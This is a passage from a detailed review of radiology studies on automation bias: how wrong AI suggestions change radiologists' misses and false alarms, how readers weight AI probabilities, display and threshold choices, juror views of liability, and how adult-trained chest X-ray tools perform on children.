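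These senior residents resisted wrong advice much better than the radiologists with almost 11 years of mammography experience in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so greater experience can't explain the difference. The written cases probably made wrong advice easier to reject. The text described the findings, so nobody had to find or interpret a faint shadow. The wrong estimates were also far from plausible, and senior residents typically gave them a confidence rating of one out of five. The simulation therefore suggests that trained doctors reject advice that clearly contradicts the evidence, but it has little bearing on ambiguous images. The residents also completed the online form unsupervised and could have looked up the answers.

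Reliance on AI can also raise confidence without changing the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents rated real mammograms first alone and then with AI. The AI changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, according to a summary by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues. When only their confidence changed, it usually rose, and in 83.4% of instances the residents cited trust in the AI as the reason. If a resident becomes more confident without looking at the mammogram again, the diagnosis is no better supported than before.

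### Findings the tool missed

Comparing readers with and without a tool gives a better measure of harm. In a 2004 mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, one group of readers used older CAD software and another did not. For cancers that the software missed, 21% of readings with CAD were correct, compared with 46% without it. However, the groups consisted of different people, so the readers without CAD may have been more skilled.

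Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, avoided this problem by testing the same radiologists with and without a sham AI. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. For each X-ray they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image and heard the experimenter read it aloud. They thought they were testing several companies' programs, but one of the researchers had chosen every answer, labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal. The analysis left out one radiologist who suspected the real purpose.

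Without AI, the remaining five radiologists failed to request a CT in 2.7% of their readings of the four cancers that the AI would later label normal. When they saw the wrong label, this rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the output. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. The five radiologists made only 20 readings of these cancers per session, so the rise is from about one miss at most to between four and seven.

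The session without AI always came first, but this order probably doesn't explain the increase in misses, because practice should have reduced them in later sessions. The choice of cancers is a bigger uncertainty. Bernstein and colleagues picked cancers that radiologists would probably recognise unaided, and argue that this made their readers harder to mislead, so the effect in practice may be larger. It could also be smaller, because AI can cause many extra misses only if radiologists find most of the cancers without it, and they may not find most of the fainter cancers that a real tool probably misses.

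A team at the University of Nottingham used a commercial tool's own errors. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with prompts from a tool made by the company Lunit. The researchers had deliberately included many errors:

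| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 26 | 14 |
| Women without cancer | 6 | 14 |

For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with the tool. The break-even calculation above uses these two percentages.

Their eyes also paused slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort, according to Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers missed so many more cancers. Some may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs*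 describes one such case, from an experiment in which physicians gave an answer before and after seeing a real tool's output. One physician correctly identified a lung cancer, then withdrew the finding when the tool did not mark it.

The fixed order of the two rounds is a more serious weakness in the Nottingham experiment than in the chest X-ray one. If the readers had become more reluctant to recall women for further tests by the second round, for reasons unrelated to the AI, they would have missed more cancers and correctly cleared more healthy women. They did both on the 28 mammograms where the tool was wrong. Hall's one piece of evidence against a general change is that the readers' eye movements stayed the same when the tool was right. Giving half of the readers the AI round first would have been a better check. The readers also had little experience of working with AI, so they may behave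 differently after a year with the same tool.

### False alarms

The chest X-ray experiment also tested errors of commission. The five radiologists read eight healthy X-rays without AI, and later with a sham AI that labeled them abnormal, for a total of 40 readings per session. Without AI, they requested a CT in 51.4% of readings, or roughly 21 unnecessary scans. With the wrong label, they requested one in 80.5% to 86.0% of readings, or roughly 32 to 34 unnecessary scans.

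*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used false marks that a commercial tool had actually made when looking for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery). Nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries, and ten of the scans had at least one false mark. Most false marks were on normal loops or branches that resemble an aneurysm. The researchers first showed the radiologists five examples of correct marks to build trust, and told them to look at the tool's marks before the original images. In each of two sessions, the radiologists read half of the scans with AI and the other half without, so practice affected both conditions about equally.

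The radiologists rated an aneurysm in each section of artery as certainly absent, likely absent, likely present or certainly present. The three inexperienced radiologists, residents with a year or less in brain imaging, chose "certainly absent" for the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 ratings when they could not see the marks, but in only 7 of 30 when they could. The count fell from 18 to 14 in the moderately experienced group, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 in the very experienced group.

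Moving from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" is not yet an error of commission, but the inexperienced radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings when they saw the marks, compared with 9 when they did not. The more experienced groups showed no significant change.

The same residents benefited most from the tool. They found every aneurysm with AI and 69% without it, which accounts for most of the rise in sensitivity across all nine radiologists, from 88% to 97%. The share of patients without an aneurysm whom the residents correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans this could also be chance. Across all nine radiologists, that share stayed at 79%. Average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136, even though half of the scans had a false mark.

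Studies without planted errors offer weak evidence that AI can lead radiologists into mistakes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of AI for finding lung nodules on CT, reports that AI improved radiologists' sensitivity. Four of the five studies that counted false positives per scan recorded more of them with AI, but the reviewers could not combine the figures into a reliable average.

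The Nottingham readers did the opposite. Without AI, they correctly cleared a median of 21% of the 14 healthy women whom the tool would wrongly flag, compared with 39% when the false prompts were on screen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these women, who remained free of cancer for three years after her mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on the image without AI, but only two did when the tool put three prompts on it.

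### Why readers accepted some false alarms and dismissed others

The experiments measured suspicion in different ways, but the direction of change is comparable.

| Experiment | What readers saw | Healthy findings treated as suspicious without AI | With a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | "Abnormal", in one session with a box | 51% | 81–86% |
| Aneurysms, inexperienced readers | An outlined spot | 37% | 77% |
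| Aneurysms, very experienced readers | An outlined spot | 37% | 37% |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | An outlined area with a score | 79% | 61% |

Experience is part of the explanation. All readers in the aneurysm experiment saw the same marks and had the same instructions, but only the residents changed their ratings significantly. The screening readers in Nottingham were also experienced. However, the aneurysm experiment had only three readers per group, and experience did not protect everyone in the chest X-ray experiment, whose six recruits had 1 to 14 years of it.

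The instruction to look at the AI's marks first could have worsened the residents' performance. A reader who starts with a mark has to find reasons to reject it, whereas one who has already judged the artery normal has an opinion to defend. Very experienced readers followed the same instruction and did no worse, so the instruction can't be enough on its own to cause the decline. Testing whether the order matters would require a second group who saw the marks last.

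The readers' expectations also differed. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists that the X-rays came from smokers aged 55 to 75, that the set contained more disease than usual, and that each program had an AUC above 0.85. A radiologist who believed this had good reason to take an "Abnormal" result seriously. In Nottingham, the tool flagged at least 40 of the 60 mammograms, correctly or not. Readers who see prompts on most images, many apparently wrong, may learn to discount the prompts.

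The scores may matter more than any of this. The Nottingham tool scored regions from 0 to 100 and displayed a prompt for any that scored at least 10, whereas the sham AI for chest X-rays gave a verdict without a score. The three prompts on the healthy woman's mammogram scored 35, 35 and 10, and a reader who had noticed the same area unaided might well find such low numbers reassuring. If so, the readers who cleared her were relying on the AI, just as they may have relied on it when it left a cancer unmarked. Comparing how readers respond to false alarms with high and low scores would test this explanation.

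The readers' performance without AI also limited how large an effect the experiments could find. Without AI, the Nottingham readers already wanted to recall 79% of the healthy women in question, so false prompts could have added at most 21 points. The chest X-ray radiologists could have done up to 49 points worse.

Fear of blame may have contributed in the aneurysm experiment. Two of the radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel obliged to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it. Their comments give some direct support to the idea that liability encourages errors of commission, but the experiment did not vary the legal risk.

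Errors of omission appeared more consistently. In all three experiments that compared aided and unaided readings, including the one with veteran screeners, readers found fewer of the cancers that the software missed when they used it than when they didn't. A skilled reader can inspect a false mark and reject it, but has to search the whole image to find a cancer that the software didn't mark. The breast cases in the resident simulation required no search, and there wrong estimates cut early residents' accuracy from 92% to 48% on cancers and from 76% to 48% on benign cases, although the second drop was not statistically significant.

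The Nottingham researchers conclude that companies should concentrate on reducing misses, since readers can dismiss false alarms. Simply lowering the operating threshold would reduce misses but add prompts, which the researchers warn against because prompts take time to read. Their readers took a median of 25 seconds for a mammogram with no prompts and 34 seconds for one with four or more. The advice also depends on readers being as skilled as theirs. For the residents in the aneurysm experiment, more false marks would probably mean more unnecessary follow-up scans. The readers in that experiment said that sensitivity mattered most, and many assumed that the company had already ensured it. They were not worried about what the tool might miss, and the experiment did not test how well they would read scans on which it missed something.

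### From laboratory error rates to practice

Sánchez objects that the simulated AI in the first mammography experiment, which gave 12 wrong suggestions out of 40, was wrong far more often than the systems in clinical use. He concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening. The same limitation applies to the Nottingham study, where the tool missed 35% of the cancers in the test set and falsely flagged 70% of the healthy women because the researchers had selected cases it got wrong.

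The chest X-ray experiment is less artificial. Its sham AI missed 4 of 45 cancers (9%) and falsely flagged 8 of 45 healthy X-rays (18%). *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three real programs on X-rays from health checks and found 0.065 to 0.147 false detections per examination, compared with 0.002 for human first readers. A radiologist using one of those programs would see a false mark on about one X-ray in every 7 to 15.

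The next table shows how much a lower error rate would change the balance. It applies the Nottingham drop of 32 points to the experiment's test set and to a hypothetical screening programme where 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and the tool misses 10% of those cancers.

| | Nottingham test set | 10,000 women screened |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 40 | 60 |
| Cancers the tool misses | 14 | 6 |
| Cancers lost because readers rely on it | 4.5 | 1.9 |
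| Improvement needed on the other cancers to make up for this | 17 points | 4 points |

To break even, readers would have to find 17 percentage points more of the cancers that the tool marks in the test set, but only 4 points more in the screening programme. A benefit of that size is plausible. For example, RSNA (2025) announced a study in which AI made radiologists more accurate on average at detecting breast cancer. The large drop in Nottingham is therefore compatible with a tool that does more good than harm overall, even though readers would miss cancers in two women that they would have found without it.

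False alarms would still be common in practice for a condition as rare as an aneurysm. The aneurysm paper assumes that 2% of patients have an aneurysm and that the tool has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. In 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag about 18 and falsely flag about 162, so only one flag in ten would be right. (The paper gives a positive predictive value of 11.3%, but that is the ratio of true flags to false ones.)

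If residents responded to those 162 false flags as they did in the experiment, they would recommend about 65 additional follow-up MRIs and find about 6 more of the 18 aneurysms that the tool flagged. The estimate of 65 may be too high, because the researchers chose scans with confusing arteries and because a senior radiologist normally checks a resident's report. Very experienced readers would order no additional scans but would gain little, since they already found 94% of the aneurysms alone.

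These calculations assume that readers respond to an error in the same way however rare errors are, but none of the experiments tested this by varying the error rate. Readers might become less careful as errors become rarer, because half an hour with a tool that is wrong on every second or third image gives them much more reason for suspicion than a year with one that is nearly always right. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned in an editorial on the Nottingham study that even experienced radiologists who are used to a tool performing well might miss a change in its performance after a software update.

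Other laboratory conditions also change how radiologists read scans. The aneurysm researchers suspect that their radiologists were more thorough than usual, because they knew what to look for and did not have a day's work waiting. Bernstein and colleagues make a similar point about fatigue, since their radiologists often took part on days reserved for research or administration. Both conditions would make the harm look smaller in the experiments than it is in practice. On the other hand, nobody in an experiment can injure a patient, so radiologists may check the AI less carefully than they would at work.

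The experiments also cover a narrow range of tasks, mostly involving cancers in adults. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for the specialists who perform ultrasounds, notes that no comparable experiment has given them deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan. An ultrasound operator chooses where to point the probe, so a wrong suggestion could affect which images are taken, and a colleague who checked the saved images later might be unable to notice the mistake.

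## Experiments on who AI helps and how its output is shown

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not whether AI helps over an ordinary mix of cases or how often radiologists ignore good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied both questions with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from Stanford's healthcare system. They read some X-rays with no added information and others with an AI tool's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. The tool, CheXpert, gave a probability for each possible finding, and the radiologists gave their own. Accuracy here means agreement with five chest specialists, who provided the reference standard.

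The tool had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its predictions with theirs would have given an AUC of 0.88. Seeing the predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the tool's by 18.3%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. With the predictions, they also took about 4% longer per patient. Clinical history, which the tool did not use, reduced their error by 4.0%.

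The average effect was flat because AI helped in some cases and hurt in others. Compared with working without AI, radiologists were more accurate when they saw that the tool gave a finding a probability below 20%, and less accurate when it gave a probability between about 20% and 60%. AI also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who would have been confident that the finding was absent.

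### Relying on AI too little and too much at once

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines two opinions:

log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds without AI).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the tool's output is in patients who have the disease than in those who don't. An ideal reader would set both weights to 1 and count only the evidence that the tool adds to what the reader has already seen. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the tool much less weight than their own reading. The model fit best when it assumed that the radiologists treated the tool's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This gives some support to the hypothesis that radiologists double count evidence, as in the pneumonia example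 above.

In that example, a hazy patch raised a radiologist's estimate of pneumonia to 31%. The tool then produced a flag that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. With *b* at 0.26 and *d* rounded to 1, the model predicts that the radiologist will raise the estimate to 39%, whatever the tool was responding to.

| What the tool responded to | Correct estimate | Radiologist's estimate |
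|---|---|---|
| Only the patch the radiologist had seen | 31% | 39% |
| A separate sign the radiologist had not seen | 64% | 39% |

The same habit therefore produces overreliance when the tool repeats what the radiologist knows, and underuse when it adds something new.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked what happened in cases where double counting should do harm. In 22.5% of judgements, treating the tool's prediction as independent evidence would push a radiologist in the wrong direction, and there AI increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 52.4%, it would push them in the right direction but possibly too far, and the error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 25.1%, it would push them in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 9.5 points. Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to a net increase of 0.2 points.

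The researchers did not register the model in advance, and it assumes that the radiologists' stated probabilities capture everything they and the tool both saw in the image. But the gains and losses at different AI predictions come directly from the experiment and would hold even if the model were wrong.

### Whether experience predicts benefit

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data from 140 of the same radiologists on 15 kinds of finding. AI's effect on individual radiologists' average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor previous use of AI predicted who would benefit.

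Radiologists' skill without AI did not predict how much AI helped them either. Yu and colleagues found no significant relationship between skill and benefit when they measured the two on different patients. When they used the same patients for both, each additional point of unaided error seemed to bring a gain of about 0.36 points, which would have suggested that the weakest readers gained most. But a radiologist who does badly on a set of X-rays partly through bad luck will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI.

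This result is compatible with the planted-error experiments in which inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead. The residents in the aneurysm experiment also gained the most from correct marks, so their gains and losses would partly cancel out in a measure of net benefit. The result may also not apply to trainees, because Yu and colleagues studied practising radiologists with a median of six years' experience.

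Other evidence on how experience affects the benefit of AI is weak. *The virtual reference radiologist* reports the largest gains among less experienced radiologists, but overall the number of readings that included the correct diagnosis rose only from 181 to 188 out of 240, which could be chance. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using AI once the analysis accounted for the type of scan. This comparison doesn't show how much AI helped either group.

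The size of the tool's error was a better predictor of whether AI helped. When the tool's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', AI reduced the radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, AI increased their error by 16.8 points. The pattern varied between findings and was reversed for bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to a tool on cases that resemble the intended patients, rather than relying on seniority.

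### Why residents changed their ratings

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also reports the reasons its ten residents chose for changing a BI-RADS category. They reread the 112 examinations with AI four weeks after the unaided session and could see their first answers. For 36.6% of the changes, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and for 32.4%, they said they trusted the AI over their own judgement. The other reasons were miscellaneous or unclear.

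Of the 216 changed categories, 131 moved closer to the opinion of two experts and 80 moved further away. Exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6% of readings, while the share of readings in which residents rated their confidence at four or five out of five rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. Residents changed about a quarter of the ratings in which they had little confidence, but only 3.6% of those in which they had the most.

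Some of these changes might have happened on a second look without AI, which the experiment did not test, but their direction closely followed the tool's output. After the tool reported high suspicion, 63 of 66 changes were to a higher category. After it reported no findings, 67 of 79 were to a lower one.

### Changing the order, display and instructions

One proposed remedy is to have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's output. Conti and colleagues note that readers in a large breast screening trial worked this way. The residents also read first, but 37.0% of their changed ratings still moved away from the experts' opinion. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then with it. Pooled results from this group and another that saw the AI in varying order still show harm to the performance of radiologists who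 had been confident that a finding was absent. Reading first therefore doesn't appear to eliminate the harm. It might reduce it, but neither study set out to compare reading first with seeing the AI from the start.

Another option is to hide the tool's output when its prediction is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of assigning each case to the tool alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI. For cloudy areas in the lungs, if a missed finding is very harmful, the best policy would involve a radiologist in 51% of cases, mostly without AI. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a similar proposal by the cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors.

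Agarwal and colleagues calculated this policy from their data and did not test it with radiologists, who might read differently if they knew that a blank display meant the tool was uncertain. The policy would also fail if the tool were confident but wrong. For example, radiologists would still see the result if the tool confidently called a healthy infant's heart enlarged.

Showing the tool's confidence is not enough by itself. The radiologists in this experiment saw the AI's probabilities, and still did worse with AI than without it when those probabilities indicated uncertainty. They might have done even worse if the tool had shown only "normal" or "abnormal", but the experiment did not test this.

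Conti and colleagues recommend tools that explain their output. Yu and colleagues think explanations might help radiologists recognise errors, but warn that they also add to the mental load. An explanation could also make a wrong answer more convincing. The simplest kind is a box around the suspicious area. The sham-AI experiment on chest X-rays used one in one session but not in the other two. Results from the three sessions differed by only about two or three missed cancers in 20 readings and two unnecessary CT requests in 40, too little to show whether the box helped.

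Matsumoto and colleagues tracked the eyes of three radiologists, one of whom seems to have been misled by misplaced boxes. On 12 X-rays, the display left a lung nodule unmarked and put a box somewhere else. The radiologist who most often agreed with the display found eight of these nodules without it and none with it, according to counts implied by the published percentages. The other two did at least as well with the display as without it. To test whether the explanation itself caused such errors, a study would need to show many readers the same wrong answer with and without the explanation.

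The evidence on thresholds conflicts. The Nottingham researchers advise reducing misses, which would favour a lower threshold if it did not also add prompts. In Yu and colleagues' analysis, however, AI predictions that were 20 to 60 points too high increased radiologists' error by 3 to 5 points, while predictions that were too low by the same amount reduced it by 2 to 3, which favours a higher threshold. Low predictions may have helped by correcting radiologists who were too suspicious, but Yu and colleagues caution against inferring how readers think from these results. Neither team varied the threshold, and the best setting may depend on the disease and the reader.

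Warnings and training have not prevented overreliance. Matsumoto and colleagues told their radiologists the display's error rates, yet one agreed with it almost every time. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists about the tool's accuracy, showed them 50 example X-rays with its output, and made them pass a comprehension test. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much this helped. The researchers also offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a $120 bonus for accuracy. The bonus made no significant difference, so carelessness is probably not the main cause of overreliance.

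Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more from AI. Training that gives radiologists feedback on their own errors might therefore help them more than a general warning about the tool's errors, but this has not yet been tested.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI tool may also have to defend that decision in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in the brain. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the case, one without AI and four with it. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when AI had found the abnormality. Telling them the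 AI's error rates softened that judgement, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

Error rates matter because a lawsuit usually concerns the rare flag that a radiologist was wrong to dismiss. In the earlier example of a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease, 990 of the tool's 1,080 flags are false. A radiologist may correctly dismiss hundreds of the false flags, but a jury would hear about only one flag, from the 90 that were correct. That gives radiologists a reason for the defensive follow-up described earlier.

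A later experiment suggests that the order of reading affects how much jurors blame a radiologist. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that researchers gave two groups, totaling nearly 300 mock jurors, a case about a missed brain bleed. In one group's version, AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then judged it normal. In the other, the radiologist did a double reading, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. The double reading may make jurors more sympathetic, according to AJMC (2026), a health news outlet. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a relative difference of almost 50% in which side the jurors took. Double reading might therefore protect radiologists legally as well as encourage a full search. But AJMC notes that nobody knows whether it would reduce blame when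 the AI misses the abnormality, and that the experiment can't predict real verdicts.

These experiments measured jurors' opinions and did not test whether radiologists defer to AI because of them. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether fear of liability made the radiologists in their study willing to raise their estimates after seeing the AI's output but not to lower them. This explanation did not fit the data, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's output strongly indicated that a finding was absent. However, the radiologists were reading old cases for research and could not be sued over the results.

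### Average benefit and hidden harm

The argument for accepting AI's errors is that AI also prevents some of the errors radiologists make without it. In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, two of the radiologists found 67.5% and 60.0% of nodules unaided and about 80% with the display, though they also raised more false alarms. Among the residents, agreement with the experts on which breasts looked suspicious enough to consider a biopsy rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no loss of agreement on the others. If a hospital withdrew such a tool because it sometimes misleads readers, radiologists would again miss findings that it helps them catch. Those misses would harm patients too, but nobody would blame the decision to remove the software. Agarwal and colleagues' results strengthen this argument, because radiologists lost much of the potential benefit by giving good advice too little weight.

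The opposing argument is that a good average can hide serious harm to particular patients. The third radiologist in the eye-tracking experiment, who agreed most with the display, found almost the same number of nodules with and without it, but the published percentages imply that they were not the same nodules.

| Nodules | Found without the display | Found with the display |
|---|---|---|
| 96 that the display marked | 79 | 95 |
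| 24 that it did not mark | 16 | 2 |
| All 120 | 95 | 97 |

Overall sensitivity was about 80% in both conditions, but it dropped sharply among patients whose nodules the display missed. An extra diagnosis for one patient doesn't make up for a missed cancer in another that the radiologist would have found alone. The fixed order of the sessions may have contributed to the drop.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss in an average. The largest AI errors in Yu and colleagues' analysis, those of more than 80 points, affected only 371 of roughly 215,000 judgements. They increased the radiologists' error by an average of 16.8 points in those judgements, but would change the overall average by only about 0.03 points.

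The losses may also fall mainly on one group. In the break-even example above, AI added 14 correct diagnoses per 100 adults with a disease and lost 12 per 100 children with it. If children made up 4% of the patients with that disease, the hospital would still gain about 13 correct diagnoses per 100 of these patients, and an audit of all patients together would make the tool look almost as good as it was for adults.

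A hospital can reasonably choose a tool by its average effect when it can't tell in advance which patients the tool will harm. But if age predicts harm, the average is a poor guide, because the hospital could use the tool for adults and withhold it from children. Agarwal and colleagues excluded children from their experiment, so their finding that AI made little difference on average and their estimates of when to hide its output may not apply to children.

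## Adult-trained tools tested on children's chest X-rays

Three studies tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR on stored chest X-rays of children to measure how often it was wrong. The Korean company Lunit developed this commercial tool for adult chest X-rays. The tool gives each type of finding a score from 0 to 100 and reports those that score above 15, a threshold chosen for adults.

### Errors concentrated in the youngest children

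*Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) tested one such tool on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or younger from one Korean hospital. A paediatric radiologist found disease on 347 of them. The tool was right on 87.5% of the X-rays, only slightly better than the 84.7% it would have got right by calling every X-ray normal. Its sensitivity was 67.2% and its specificity 91.1%.

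The researchers then left out enlarged hearts, which doctors judge by a different cut-off in newborns. The tool was still wrong on 238 X-rays, and 81.5% of these errors were in children aged 2 or younger, who accounted for only a third of the X-rays. In older children, its accuracy was 96.9%, close to the 97% to 99% the company reports for adults.

| Enlarged hearts left out | Aged 2 or younger (implied) | Older than 2 |
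|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | About 53% | 86.4% |
| Specificity | About 84% | 97.9% |
| X-rays with a wrong result | About 25% | 3.1% |

The tool's sensitivity of 53% is below the 63% break-even point in the earlier example, so readers who deferred to it as much as in that example would find more disease in these children without it.

Two cases in the paper fit the anatomical explanations given earlier. The tool gave a 3-month-old's normal heart a score of 56 for enlargement, and marked a 4-month-old's normal thymus as consolidation and a nodule, with a score of 88. Across all ages, about 136 of its 154 reports of an enlarged heart were wrong.

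The true error rate may be higher, because the radiologist who set the reference standard looked at the tool's results before accepting or rejecting them. If automation bias led the radiologist to accept some doubtful marks, the study would have counted those marks as correct.

### A high AUC with missed pneumothoraces

Shin, Han and colleagues (2024) looked for better thresholds in a larger study of X-rays from the same hospital, *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*. They used 4,727 X-rays to choose the thresholds and 2,630 later ones to check them. The first set covers the months of the 2022 study, so the two papers are not independent tests.

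For pneumothorax, air that has escaped around the lung, the tool had an AUC of 0.996 over all ages and 0.978 in children aged 2 or younger. Yet at the adult threshold of 15, it detected only half of the pneumothoraces in that youngest group. The AUC was still high because nearly all the young children with a pneumothorax scored higher than nearly all those without one, even when their scores were below 15. At a threshold of 3, the tool detected all the pneumothoraces in that group, but its specificity fell from 99.8% to 94.3%.

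This problem doesn't show in the overall sensitivity of 94.8%, because most pneumothoraces were in teenagers. The average age in the 192 X-rays with pneumothoraces was 15.7 years, and the published rates imply that only 8 came from children aged 2 or younger. In 2022, when the tool detected 98.5% of pneumothoraces, the researchers had suggested it could screen for critical cases. The later breakdown by age gives little support for using it that way in babies.

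The new threshold also did less well on the later X-rays. Sensitivity in the youngest group rose only from 40% to 60%, apparently because the tool detected three of five pneumothoraces instead of two. Laborie and colleagues' review reports this improvement as 50% to 60%, but it takes the first figure from one set of X-rays and the second from the other. False alarms in the later set rose from about 3 to 31 per 1,000 X-rays without a pneumothorax. One extra detection is far too few to show that the lower threshold is worth the extra false alarms. The case numbers are also uncertain, because the paper's text lists fewer missed pneumothoraces than its tables imply.

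### The Freiburg study

In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025), Prerana Agarwal, Rau and colleagues tested the tool at the University of Freiburg in Germany on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14. Their reference standard was stronger. A chest radiologist read each X-ray in a separate session, using CT scans, laboratory results and the child's history where available. The team compared this reading with the original hospital report, and two radiologists settled any disagreements.

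The researchers looked for seven kinds of finding and counted a child as positive if at least one was present.

| | Ages 2–6 | Ages 7–14 | All children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 509 | 449 | 958 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 88.1% | 86.2% | 87.5% |
| Specificity | 74.0% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 57.0% | 56.8% | 56.6% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. The abstract mistakenly attributes the whole group's sensitivity and specificity to the older children, which understates their specificity by 8 points.

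The two age groups' AUCs differed by only 0.05, but the tool falsely flagged 26% of the younger children without disease, compared with about 10% of the older ones. Its positive results were equally likely to be correct in both groups because disease was about twice as common in the younger children. A doctor who tracked only how often positive results were correct would therefore miss the tool's higher false-positive rate in younger children.

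Results also varied by finding. The tool detected 122 of 144 consolidations, but only 10 of 24 cases of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). It detected all six cases in which a mass had widened the mediastinum, but also produced 71 false positives. The researchers suggest that the thymus may have caused some of these. Only two children had a pneumothorax, and the tool detected both. This is weak evidence of safety, since a tool that detects half of all pneumothoraces would have a one in four chance of detecting both.

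The paper lists Lunit among the authors' affiliations. It states that the company provided technical support but had no role in the study's design, data collection, analysis or the decision to publish. The authors call their validation independent, but the affiliation is a reason to want a team with no company affiliation to repeat it.

### Moving the threshold in opposite directions

The Freiburg researchers calculated that the best threshold for the children in their study was 44.5, almost three times the adult setting. The next table converts the study's percentages into numbers of children.

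| Threshold | Diseased children detected, of 200 | Diseased children missed | False alarms, of 758 without disease | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 175 | 25 | 134 | 57% |
| 44.5 | 160 | 40 | About 58 | About 73% |

The higher threshold avoids about 76 false alarms but misses 15 more children with disease, or about five false alarms avoided for each extra missed case. The researchers say this supports safer use of the tool, but that is true only if missing a diseased child does less than five times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm means a radiologist takes a second look and a missed case delays treatment for a chest mass, the adult threshold could be safer. The researchers also tested the new threshold on the same children they had used to choose it, so it may do worse on others.

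Shin and colleagues found that the best thresholds were mostly lower than 15: 6 for fluid around the lung, 11 for pneumothorax and 14 for consolidation, with nodules unchanged at 15. They say they prioritised sensitivity, but that can't explain why the two teams' thresholds moved in different directions, because both teams chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. That sum weights the two measures equally, so the threshold moves in whichever direction gains more of one than it loses of the other.

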